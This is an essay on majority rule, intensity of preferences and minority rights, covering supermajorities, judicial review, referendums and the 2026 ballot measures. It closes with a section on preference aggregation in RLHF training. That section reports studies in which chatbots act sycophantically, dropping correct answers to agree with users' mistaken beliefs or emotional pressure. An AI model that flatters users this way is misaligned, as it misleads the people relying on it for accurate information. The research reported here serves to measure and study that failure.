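Buchanan and Tullock have a more general way to judge which decisions need a high threshold. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows who will be on the winning side. She expects to lose something whenever others outvote her, and this expected loss falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero at unanimity. She also expects to spend time and effort reaching agreement. The time and effort needed increase with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, where each person can hold out for a bigger share of the benefit.

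She picks the threshold with the lowest total of the two costs. With invented figures for a town of 100, the choice might look like this.

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted: street lights | Cost of being outvoted: taking land | Cost of reaching agreement | Total: street lights | Total: taking land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 60 | 2 | 12 | 62 |
| 67 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 47 |
| 90 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 32 |
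| 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

She would choose majority rule for street lights and require 90 votes to take someone's land. Buchanan and Tullock's own example is a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot and may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. They argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if agreement cost nothing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* complains that most scholars had not analysed the cost of agreement, and so had overlooked the only economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

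The model favors people who block change over people who need it. If one objector stops the repairs under unanimity, the tenant in the damp flat has suffered no cost from being outvoted, by the model's definition. Buchanan and Tullock do count good bargains that never happen as part of the cost of agreement, but people need something to offer before they can bargain. Black residents of Mississippi in 1950 could hardly have bought every white voter's consent to giving them the vote.

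### Do higher thresholds protect minorities at all?

*Voting Squared* cites the political scientist Anthony McGann, who argued in 2004 that minorities are safer under majority rule. Suppose the town has 38 homeowners, 37 tenants and 25 farmers, and each group votes together. Under majority rule, any two groups can pass a law, so the farmers are as useful an ally as anyone. If a law needs 67 votes, homeowners and tenants can pass it together, and either group can block it alone. Nobody has a reason to bargain with the farmers, because they can't block a law or give either of the other groups enough votes to pass one.

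They also cannot easily escape a bad law. Under majority rule they need one of the other groups to help repeal it, and under the two-thirds rule they need both. Raising the threshold can only increase the number of laws that a group and its allies cannot overturn. This argument is good for groups that can find allies, but much weaker for a minority that everyone else dislikes, since each new majority may leave it out.

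Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2013), finds that supermajority rules began as a way to reach decisions when unanimity failed. They let medieval cardinals, for example, elect a pope even if a few held out. People have relied on such rules to restrain majorities only for the last two centuries or so, and she thinks they are unsuited to the job. She calls them a "blunt instrument". They help powerful people block redistribution, and can stop new rights as easily as they preserve old ones. She notes that sixteen American states require a supermajority to raise taxes. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the constitution, won more than two thirds of the vote in Congress but needed 38 states to ratify it. It stopped at 35, though seven more votes across three state senates would have been enough.

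She also objects that the rule weighs citizens' judgements unequally and so fails to treat them with equal respect. Defenders can reply, as Law & Liberty does, that it treats every voter identically. Both descriptions are accurate, because under a two-thirds rule one vote against a change cancels two votes for it, but anybody may cast the stronger vote. The rule is therefore less disrespectful than one under which the town gave named people extra votes, but it becomes more so when the same people are always content with how things are.

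Schwartzberg would keep majority rule, except for juries and a narrow set of civil and political rights, but add procedures that give people time to reflect. Ancient Athens did something like this when it made the assembly meet twice to approve a treaty. A delay might also help with the intensity problem, because a majority that hardly cares may not turn up a second time. But the minority would have to return too, which is harder for some people, such as a nurse who works nights, than for others, such as a retiree.

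### How a right differs from a heavy weight

In the earlier example, 990 residents want to keep a family of ten out of the public pool. If the town gave each member of the family 50 votes, the family would still lose by 990 to 500. A large enough crowd can outvote the family whatever weight its votes are given. A right to use the pool would protect the family regardless of how many residents objected or how strongly they felt.

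Dworkin described rights as trumps. The comparison fits because a right rules out certain reasons altogether instead of just outweighing them. The neighbours' dislike of the family can't justify excluding them, but an outbreak of infectious disease might, so even a strong right can have limits.

A right also protects people who don't feel strongly about the issue. Someone who goes to a service once a year has the same freedom of worship as someone who goes daily, and a tenant who doesn't know that the council plans to evict her still has her right to stay.

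The same rigidity can do a lot of harm. If owners have an absolute right to keep their land, a man who doesn't much care about his empty shed can stop a hospital from being built. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution gives owners a weaker right. The government may take property for public use, but it has to pay the owner. This makes the majority consider the owner's loss without letting him block the project. However, somebody has to estimate that loss, and *Voting Squared* suggests that owners may get less than the property is worth to them.

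### The dispute over judges

People disagree about which rights they have, so someone must settle the question. Under judicial review, courts may strike down laws that they think violate a right. Ely defended a limited version in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted judges to keep the political process open and to protect groups that can't protect themselves in it because of prejudice. Judges would have to work out why a group keeps losing, but they wouldn't have to measure how strong its preferences are.

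*Voting Squared* cites the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Laurence Tribe among Ely's critics. Ackerman argued that a close-knit minority may find it fairly easy to organise, while people who are scattered or can hide what they have in common may need more help. Tribe pointed out that judges can't easily tell prejudice from principled disapproval.

Dworkin went further and denied that majority voting is fair in itself. Waldron's *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010) examines Dworkin's main example, in which an overcrowded boat will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. A vote would doom the least popular passenger, so drawing lots would be fairer. Dworkin concluded that a court doesn't make a country less democratic by overruling a majority, and that it makes the country more democratic if it decides correctly about rights.

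Waldron agrees about the lifeboat but thinks it is a poor model for legislation. The passengers shouldn't vote on whom to drown, but they could reasonably vote on whether to draw lots or to choose those least likely to survive. Voting on a law is usually more like voting on that principle.

"The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006) gives his general argument, which applies to countries with reasonably fair elections and a working legislature, where most citizens take rights seriously but disagree about what they require. He argues that nobody has shown that courts in these countries reach better answers than legislatures. Judges spend much of their effort on precedent and the wording of old texts, while legislators can discuss the moral question itself. Legislators can also tell a citizen on the losing side that she had an equal say in choosing them, which judges cannot.

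Judges also settle their own disagreements by voting. Waldron's *Five to Four* (2014) uses the example of *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court overturned part of a campaign finance law by five votes to four. The law had passed by 240 to 189 in the House and 60 to 40 in the Senate. Dworkin answered that a vote in the highest court is different because no higher court can check it. Waldron accepts that this clears Dworkin of inconsistency, but says it doesn't explain why a bare majority of judges should decide. He doesn't claim that this discredits judicial review. Nebraska requires the votes of five of its seven supreme court judges to strike down a law, and North Dakota requires four of five, which gives the legislature the benefit of the doubt.

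*In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that anyone committed to individual rights must weigh the loss of an equal say against whatever courts add by reaching better decisions, and that critics have to show the loss is greater. That is a fair demand, but better decisions are hard to count on. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and trains. In 1954 it ruled against segregated schools, but ten years later barely one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederacy went to school with white children. Desegregation became much faster after Congress acted.

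Waldron allows that his argument may fail where prejudice isolates a minority from possible allies. Judges can then help if they are less prejudiced than voters or legislators. Vermeule's *The Force of Majority Rule* gives a reason to expect their help to matter most when the majority is half-hearted. It develops the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen's view that a clear and lasting majority would get its way on great national questions whatever the constitution provided. On lesser questions, a majority may not be paying attention, and institutions can then protect a minority.

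### Religious dress, a waste site and a tax

Suppose 4 of the town's 100 residents wear a headscarf, turban or skullcap, and 70 mildly favour banning religious dress in council jobs. The ban passes under both majority rule and a two-thirds rule. If the ban already exists, a two-thirds rule makes it harder for the four to get it repealed. A right to religious freedom protects them much better, though judges have to decide what it covers. American courts usually strike down laws that single out a minority's religious practices. But in 1990 the Supreme Court let Oregon refuse unemployment benefits to men who had lost their jobs for taking peyote in a religious ceremony, because the drug law applied to everyone. American courts might therefore strike down a ban on headscarves but uphold a ban on all headgear. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face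 in public.

Suppose the town wants to put a waste site in a district where 10 people live. Each of them would lose 12 units and each of the other 90 would gain 1, so total welfare would fall by 30. The plan would still pass by 90 to 10. Rights offer little help, because few constitutions give people a right not to live near a dump. This vote resembles the one in the lifeboat, because the majority is choosing whom to harm. The town could instead vote on how to choose a site, before anyone knows which district will be chosen.

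It could also require full compensation. The 90 people in the majority would then owe the neighbours 120 but gain only 90 in total, so they would give up the plan. If each neighbour would lose only 5, the majority could pay the full 50 and still be better off. A veto for the district would give the neighbours more power than a right to compensation. They could demand almost all of the majority's gain, and if every district had a veto, there might be nowhere to put the waste.

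The tax is a harder test of whether an intense minority deserves protection. Suppose the town takes £19,000 from each of its five richest residents and gives £1,000 to each of the other 95. If a pound matters a tenth as much to the rich as to their neighbours, each rich resident's loss is equivalent to a neighbour losing £1,900, nearly twice what each neighbour gains. The five are therefore an intense minority, but the total gain in welfare is ten times the total loss.

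Five people can't block a tax in a popular vote under a two-thirds rule. In a council that needs two thirds to raise taxes, they need the support of only just over a third of the members, and money helps them get it. A right to compensation for seized property doesn't normally cover taxes. A right against arbitrary confiscation might stop the town from singling out five people it disliked, but it would still allow an ordinary tax on high incomes. Allowing the tax seems the better result here, because the five feel strongly but have little claim to win.

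Self-government is another option when a minority lives in one place. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, a 2025 essay by Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, observes that federalism shields local majorities from national ones. Self-government would help the religious minority only if its members lived in the same area, and it could let the rich residents form their own town and stop contributing. People who are a minority even locally may end up worse off, as Black southerners did under state governments that white voters controlled. Some divided countries, including Lebanon and Bosnia, guarantee ethnic or religious groups a share of power wherever their members live. These guarantees protect the groups that the constitution names but can leave out everyone else.

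### Do these protections misfire?

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl argue that existing protections give minorities either too little power or too much, because none adjusts that power to how much the minority cares about a particular decision. They regard judicial review as a delayed supermajority rule. Judges stay in office long after the coalition that appointed them has lost power, so a minority's protection depends on whether its allies won elections a generation ago.

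They also point out that most disputed laws help many people and hurt a few. Zoning may improve a neighbourhood but drive out its poorest tenants, and rules against money laundering may burden Arab Americans who run honest businesses in the Middle East. Judges have no reliable way to find out how much each side cares. American liberals and conservatives agree that courts should protect minorities with strong interests, but liberals tend to think of racial minorities and conservatives of property owners.

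Posner and Weyl had founded a company to sell quadratic voting, their proposed replacement, but their criticism should be judged on its merits. It is convincing against supermajority rules. A supermajority threshold protects a minority only if the minority is large enough and prefers the status quo, and neither condition is a good guide to how much its members would lose.

The criticism is less convincing against rights. A court that protects the four residents' religious dress doesn't need to know whether they care ten times as much as the majority or only twice as much, and their protection shouldn't lapse if one of them cares less next year. The criticism is much stronger for the waste site, because no general right settles where to put the waste and the town has to estimate what the site's neighbours would lose.

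## Should minority rights be decided by referendum?

A right to wear a headscarf at work offers little protection if voters can remove it at the next election. Most established democracies rarely put legislation to a popular vote, as the political scientist Todd Donovan notes, but Switzerland and several American states do so regularly. Many of these votes have decided what rights a minority should have.

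Critics argue that a referendum makes the intensity problem worse because it isolates a single question. In a legislature, members who care a great deal about one bill can trade votes on others or try to amend it. In the town, an exemption for the people the measure hurts most might reduce each of the 60 supporters' gains from 1 to 0.8 and each of the 40 opponents' losses from 3 to 0.5. The amended measure would raise total welfare by 48 − 20 = 28 instead of lowering it by 60. Each supporter would give up only 0.2, so their representatives would need little in return for agreeing to the amendment. In a referendum, voters can only accept or reject the original measure, and the 60 supporters vote to accept it.

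Defenders of referendums reply that people who care more are more likely to vote, and can also collect signatures, campaign and give money. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures can force a national vote on a new law, so parliament has a reason to consult groups that might start a petition.

However, a petition only gets a question onto the ballot, and a minority's opponents can use one too. The campaign to ban minarets in Switzerland collected about 113,000 signatures, more than the 100,000 it needed. Campaign money may also come from an institution whose members disagree. The Mormon church gave $1 million to help defeat a 2026 measure to lift Idaho's abortion ban, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026), and its position shocked some women in the church.

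Turnout does little to filter out people with weak preferences when a question about rights shares a ballot with a presidential election, because someone who has already come to vote for president can mark one more box with almost no extra effort. In November 2008, 79% of California's registered voters took part, and only about 2.5% of them left Proposition 8, on same-sex marriage, blank.

Linking several questions on one ballot could let voters show which matter most to them. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested this with 647 Californians and four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. One group had a vote on each initiative plus a bonus vote for any of them. The other used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which each person could cast four ordinary votes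 or a smaller number of heavier ones. Neither system changed any result. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers. On average, a minority won at least one initiative in 35% of the simulations with bonus votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting. Measured welfare was higher than under majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant, and some minority victories lowered it. Casella and Sanchez measured welfare by asking each person to divide 100 points among the initiatives, which assumes that everyone has the same total stakes. Undocumented immigrants, who had the most to lose from the immigration initiative, could not have voted under either system.

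### How often do minorities lose?

In *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, Gamble (1997) examined more than three decades of American ballot measures on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official English and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums. Gamble argued that direct democracy lacks the filters that a representative system applies to majority opinion.

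California's legislature banned racial discrimination in much of the housing market in 1963. The following year, about 65% of voters approved an amendment that overrode the ban, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1967. Dyck and Lascher found that 15 California initiatives from 1946 to 2016 aimed to restrict minority rights and only one aimed to expand civil rights. Murray and Shaw (2026) describe sixty years in which opponents of the civil rights movement repeatedly turned to direct democracy, though they add that progressives have also used it successfully.

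In a 1998 reply to Gamble, Donovan and Shaun Bowler argued that the size of the electorate matters. Madison had expected majority tyranny to be more likely in small communities because a single group can dominate them more easily. Donovan and Bowler found that measures against gay rights did worse in statewide votes than in local ones, so a sample with many local votes could exaggerate the danger to minorities. In 2007, Donald Haider-Markel and two co-authors reexamined votes on gay rights and reached a conclusion closer to Gamble's, that minorities tend to lose.

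When all ballot measures are counted, most voters in every racial group in California have been on the winning side most of the time. But a group can win on bonds, taxes and parks and still lose the few votes that matter most to it.

A referendum pass rate can't show whether minorities would have done better in a legislature. Suppose voters approve 78 of 100 measures that restrict minority rights. The referendums protected minorities if legislators would have passed 90 of the 100, but harmed them if legislators would have passed only 40. Campaigners also choose which questions to raise, and they have little reason to pay for a petition if they expect to lose the vote. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka, who points out that legislatures passed nearly all of the South's segregation laws and that elected representatives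 interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

In his 2013 book *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights*, Daniel Lewis compared American states with and without direct democracy and found that those with it were more likely to adopt policies such as bans on same-sex marriage. This comparison is better evidence than a pass rate, but the two groups of states differ in other ways. For example, the initiative is much less common in the South, and statistical controls may not capture all the differences between southern politics and politics elsewhere.

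### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

Until the early 2000s, nearly four fifths of Swiss municipalities let local citizens vote on each immigrant's application for citizenship. Applicants had usually lived in the country for at least 12 years and had already passed background checks and an interview. In most municipalities, citizens voted by a show of hands at an assembly. In a few, they received leaflets describing the applicants and cast secret ballots.

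Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) used those leaflets in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* to study what influenced voters. They found that country of origin mattered more than any other applicant characteristic, and that voters were over ten times more likely to reject people from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than people from countries such as Italy. The applicants stood to gain a permanent right to stay and a vote, while a voter who had never met them had very little at stake.

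In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that municipalities could not decide citizenship applications by secret ballot. Rejected applicants have a right to appeal, so whoever rejects them has to give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot don't do. A second ruling in 2004, and the cantonal laws that followed, ended many of the assembly votes as well. About 600 municipalities had to hand the decision to their elected councils.

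Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared each one before and after it switched away from popular votes, and adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year. Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points, or roughly 60%, and it kept rising over the next three years.

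This design supports a causal claim because the municipalities didn't choose to switch, so the change can't simply be a sign that residents had become friendlier to immigrants. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, which means that applicants couldn't have waited for an easier system. Several other checks point the same way:

| Possible explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
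| Citizenship rates were already rising faster in these municipalities | No such trend in the five years before the switch |
| The court rulings changed attitudes everywhere | No unusual rise in municipalities that didn't switch |
| Something else happened locally at the same time | No change in the rate for foreigners married to Swiss citizens, whose applications a federal office decides |

The study is much weaker evidence that councils do better because they take intensity into account. Hainmueller and Hangartner credit the duty to give reasons and the threat of an appeal, neither of which depends on how strongly the applicants felt. Councillors may have been just as prejudiced as voters, but they had to defend a rejection in public and possibly in court. The switch to councils helped most in the most xenophobic municipalities and for the groups that faced the most hostility. Successful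 appeals raised approval rates only where politicians made the decision.

Discussion before the vote seems to have made little difference. Moving the decision to a council raised citizenship rates by 72% where citizens had met in an assembly and by 80% where they had voted in secret.

The result may not carry over to laws on marriage or religion. A councillor who rejects an application is applying existing standards to one person and must give reasons, and a court can check whether she applied the standards fairly. A legislator who votes for a new law usually doesn't have to give reasons.

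### Four national and state votes

The official results of four well-known referendums show how differently such votes can turn out.

| Vote | Proposal | Voted yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Ban same-sex marriage (Proposition 8) | 52.2% | 79% |
| Switzerland, 2009 | Ban new minarets | 57.5% | 54% |
| Ireland, 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62.1% | 61% |
| Australia, 2023 | Create an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice | 39.9% | 90% |

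In California and Switzerland, legislators sided with the minority, but most voters did not. California's legislature had passed bills to allow same-sex marriage in 2005 and 2007, and the governor vetoed both. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament had recommended rejecting the minaret ban. The legislators may have understood how much the minority stood to lose, or they may just have been more liberal than the average voter.

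In Switzerland's 2009 vote to ban new minarets, a majority with weak preferences seems to have overridden people with much more at stake. Most of the country's Muslims were foreigners who could not vote. The country had only four minarets, so hardly any supporter of the ban lived near one, though supporters may still have felt strongly about the issue.

Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage is a counterexample to the claim that minorities always lose. Some emigrants flew home to vote, which suggests they felt strongly, but their votes don't account for the margin of more than 460,000. Most of the people who voted yes were not gay and had little to gain personally. They had listened to other people's claims and given them weight, as Tanasoca thinks citizens should.

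Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up less than 4% of Australia's population, and most polls found that a majority of them supported the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body in the constitution. Voting is compulsory, so people who cared little had to vote too. Still, many opponents objected on principle that giving one group its own constitutional body violated political equality. Supporters thought the Voice would help Indigenous people's interests receive equal consideration.

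### The votes of November 2026

In one of several American referendums on minority rights held on November 3, 2026, Virginia voters removed the ban on same-sex marriage that they had added to the state constitution in 2006. The change has little immediate effect, since the Supreme Court made such bans unenforceable in 2015. Voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii had repealed similar provisions in 2024 (McFall, 2026, *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*). California's majority took sixteen years to reverse Proposition 8, and couples who wanted to marry in 2009 could hardly have been expected to wait that long.

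*3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot Vote to Protect* (Houghtaling, 2026) reports the results of four state votes on abortion as of the following day. Measures protecting abortion rights won 63% of the vote in Nevada and 62% in Virginia. In Missouri, 55% of voters rejected a ban on most abortions, while in Idaho 56% voted to keep their state's ban. Abortion doesn't fit the pattern of a mild majority and an intense minority very well, because many people on both sides care intensely. Opponents also believe that abortion harms someone who cannot vote.

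The Missouri measure would also have banned hormones, puberty blockers and transition surgery for minors. KFF's *Abortion on the Ballot in 2026* (2026) asked Missouri voters extra questions because the ballot combined the two issues. The package resembles a vote trade, but the people who wrote it set the terms, and voters could only accept or refuse them. A Missourian who wanted one ban and not the other had to decide which mattered more to her. The result therefore doesn't show what Missourians think about transgender care.

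Measures restricting transgender people passed in four other states (Reberkenny, 2026, *Anti-trans ballot measures pass in four states, setting up new legal battles*). Colorado's requires transgender students at state-funded schools and colleges to join teams that match their sex assigned at birth (The Advocate, 2026, *Colorado votes to restrict sports participation for transgender students*). *Trump's Education Agenda Gets a Boost on an Otherwise Punishing Night* (Walsh, 2026) covers four sports measures, including Washington's Initiative 638, which bars transgender girls from girls' sports.

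Colorado and Washington usually vote Democratic. *Officials are already resisting new blue-state restrictions on transgender athletes* (Meltzer, 2026) cites polls in which large majorities, including many Democrats, are uncomfortable with transgender athletes in girls' and women's sports. The polls don't establish whether that discomfort is mild or intense. Very few students are transgender athletes, and most of those at school are too young to vote, as are most of the girls they would compete against. Elected officials in both states have joined the opponents of the new restrictions. One member of Seattle's school board argued that it takes more than one vote to know the will of the people.

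### Two different objections

People who object to deciding minority rights by referendum may mean that a majority with weak preferences could outvote a minority with strong ones. They may also mean that nobody should vote on the question, because it concerns a right. People who dislike a referendum's result often make both objections, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose 80 of the town's 100 residents want something that the other 20 oppose.

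| Proposal | Gain to each of the 80 | Loss to each of the 20 | Total welfare | Does a mild majority override an intense minority? | Is a right at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the 20's place of worship | 1 | 6 | −40 | Yes | Yes |
| Close the 20's place of worship | 6 | 6 | +360 | No | Yes |
| Move the bus depot to the 20's street | 1 | 6 | −40 | Yes | No |

In the second row the majority cares just as much as the minority, so the intensity problem doesn't arise. Neither vote credits nor skilful bargaining in a legislature would save the place of worship, because the 80 would care too much to trade the closure away. Anyone who still thinks the closure is wrong must believe that the majority should not be allowed to decide the matter, however strongly it feels. In the bus depot case, by contrast, nobody has a right to a street without buses, but the 20 can fairly complain that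 the town has ignored how much they would lose.

Proposition 8 may belong in the second row. Many of its supporters acted on deep religious conviction, and the two sides together spent more than $80 million. If the majority cared intensely, showing that same-sex couples did too would not alone have justified overturning the result. The couples' better argument was that other people's feelings, however strong, gave them no authority over who could marry.

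That argument applies to Ireland too, even though the minority won. Gay couples had to ask strangers for permission to marry, and a fair-minded majority gave it. But the Irish constitution can be amended only by referendum, and a right that 62% of voters endorsed may be harder to attack than one that a court announced.

One compromise would let voters extend rights but not remove them. This would allow the Irish vote and rule out the minaret ban. It wouldn't help much with abortion, because each side in Missouri thought the other was trying to take away someone's rights, and somebody would have to decide which was correct before the vote.

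## Should an AI give weight to how strongly its users feel?

Companies that build AI chatbots also have to turn many people's preferences into one result. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people choose. Each choice is like a vote in a referendum, because it shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Intensity also matters once the chatbot is in use, when a user is upset or insistent, or when several people who share it disagree.

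### Training on comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it relies on comparisons because people can't give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better.

From these choices the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores has to predict how often people choose one answer over the other. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

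chance that a person chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its score ends up about 0.41 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether the 40 find A slightly irritating or would be seriously harmed by following it.

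Real people are less consistent. They sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when their preference is weak, so their choices give some evidence of how strongly they feel. The last column of the table assumes that people pick the answer they prefer 73% of the time if the difference is worth 1 unit of welfare to them, 95% of the time if it is worth 3, and almost always if it is worth 9.

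| Gain from A to each of the 60 | Loss from A to each of the 40 | Total welfare | A's share without slips | A's share with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +20 | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 3 | −60 | 60% | 46% |
| 3 | 9 | −180 | 60% | 57% |

In the second row, the intense minority wins because the 60 care so little that they often slip and pick B. In the third row, everyone cares three times as much, so slips are rare and A wins again, although it now does three times as much harm.

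Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse training on people who disagree and who make this kind of mistake. They point out that RLHF fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, so it trains the chatbot to please a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, with noticing that these scores give answers the same ranking as the Borda count, which here means the share of its comparisons that each answer wins.

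Gölz and his co-authors then calculate the distortion of several training methods, meaning how far average welfare can fall short of the best achievable level in the worst case. The results depend on β, which is higher when people choose the better answer more reliably. Each person's welfare from an answer ranges from 0 to 1. At a β of 5, someone who gets a welfare of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. For large values of β, the worst-case ratios are roughly as follows.

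| Method | If training can change the chatbot freely | If the chatbot must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Grows exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |

An example with a β of 5 shows why no method can avoid some loss. Suppose a fifth of users get 1 unit of welfare from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 units from each of the other answers. The minority nearly always picks A, and the majority cares so little that it picks A 38% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and the other answers also tie with one another. A provides an average of 0.2 units and each of the others only 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes A. A method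 can only guess, and if there are many other answers, it will probably pick one of the worse ones.

Nash learning, which has the best possible guarantee, looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mix the chatbot is allowed to produce. RLHF can do far worse because its scores depend on which answers people compared. Suppose 97% of users get 1 unit from answer C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while the other 3% get 1 unit from B and nothing from A or C. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. If the original model hardly ever gives answer C and the chatbot must stay close to that model, training pushes the chatbot towards B. Users then get an average of 0.03 units from B, when they would have got 0.19 from A.

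In this case RLHF gives a tiny, intense minority too much influence. The method collects no reliable information about people who care a lot, so it isn't consistently biased for or against them.

Like other results on distortion, these describe the worst case and don't show how often it occurs. They also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that fits the same formula to users' choices, so the model at the top may serve users worse on average than one below it. The more recent *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for groups of users.

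### Asking people how much better

Developers can also ask people how much better their preferred answer is. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, it had people mark the answer they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Training then aimed for a wider gap between the two answers' scores where people had reported a bigger difference. But as with other ratings, people may use these labels differently.

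In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use money to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and model B improves the style of two other answers, which is worth 0.2 each. B wins two comparisons out of three, though A is plainly the better model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons of which answer is better can always find the model its developer would prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, doesn't solve this. Nearly everyone will choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally important.

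Five people stated how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The highest values went to improvements that seem to matter. In one pair, the losing answer to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?", and the stated value was 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately but one was more polished, and the value was 0.13. The extra question made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the stated values predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

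This is good evidence that people can report how much an improvement matters, but it doesn't solve the intensity problem. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy a single preference, the developer's, rather than combine different people's preferences. They also divide each person's values by how widely they vary, so someone who would pay between $1 and $10 for improvements counts the same as someone who would pay between 10 cents and $1. This removes the advantage of the rich, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two people care, as relative utilitarianism does.

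Nobody in the experiment had to pay, either. People hired to judge answers about data structures have little reason to exaggerate, but people would have much more reason to if they knew their replies would shape what a chatbot tells millions of users about abortion.

A less direct way to gauge how strongly people feel is to time their choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) treats the time people take to choose as extra information. Someone who decides at once may find the choice easy because one answer is far better. Response time is harder to fake than a self-reported number, but some people are quicker than others, so a fast reader with a mild preference could seem to feel more strongly than a slow reader with a strong one.

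### One upset user

A chatbot in use often has only one person's preferences to consider, and that person may express them forcefully. Strong feeling can be evidence that something important is at stake. If a father writes in a panic that his toddler has swallowed a button battery, the chatbot should tell him to get emergency help before it explains how batteries damage the throat. A calm message about the same battery would be just as urgent, because the swallowed battery already shows what is at stake. His panic is useful evidence mainly if he has left out the details.

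A user's feelings are much weaker evidence about facts than about preferences. A user's insistence makes a claim more likely to be true only if people who are right insist more than people who are wrong. A passenger may insist that her train leaves at five because she is looking at her ticket, or because she misremembers. Asking how she knows helps a chatbot much more than measuring how annoyed she sounds.

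*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) describes tests that attach emotional remarks of different strengths to factual questions. One question is which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen. The user suggests nitrogen, but the answer is hydrogen regardless of how upset the user is.

AI models don't reliably keep to this. Researchers call the problem sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers gave chatbots different standing instructions and then pressured them in conversations about factual questions. With no special instructions, the chatbots answered 59.6% of the questions correctly. Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised this to 81.9%, and instructions to be strongly sycophantic lowered it to 8.7%.

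A simple instruction doesn't help every model, though. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users just stated a mistaken belief, and all three models tested gave wrong answers that matched it. Telling DeepSeek and Doubao not to be sycophantic did not make them more accurate. When the models reasoned before answering, they were less likely to change a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's mistaken one.

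A user's emotions can also affect a model's moral judgements. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' verdicts on people's behaviour with and without a remark about the user's mood, such as "I've been feeling sad lately." When the user mentioned distress earlier in the conversation, Claude's rate of switching from blaming the user to clearing them rose by 16 percentage points. Sadness usually has no bearing on who was at fault, though it is a good reason to deliver the verdict more gently.

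The size of these effects depends on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat products that ordinary people use with the developer interfaces that let researchers automate tests. The figures are for what the paper calls moral sycophancy, and the chat figures are rounded from three runs.

| Model | Developer interface | Chat product |
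|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
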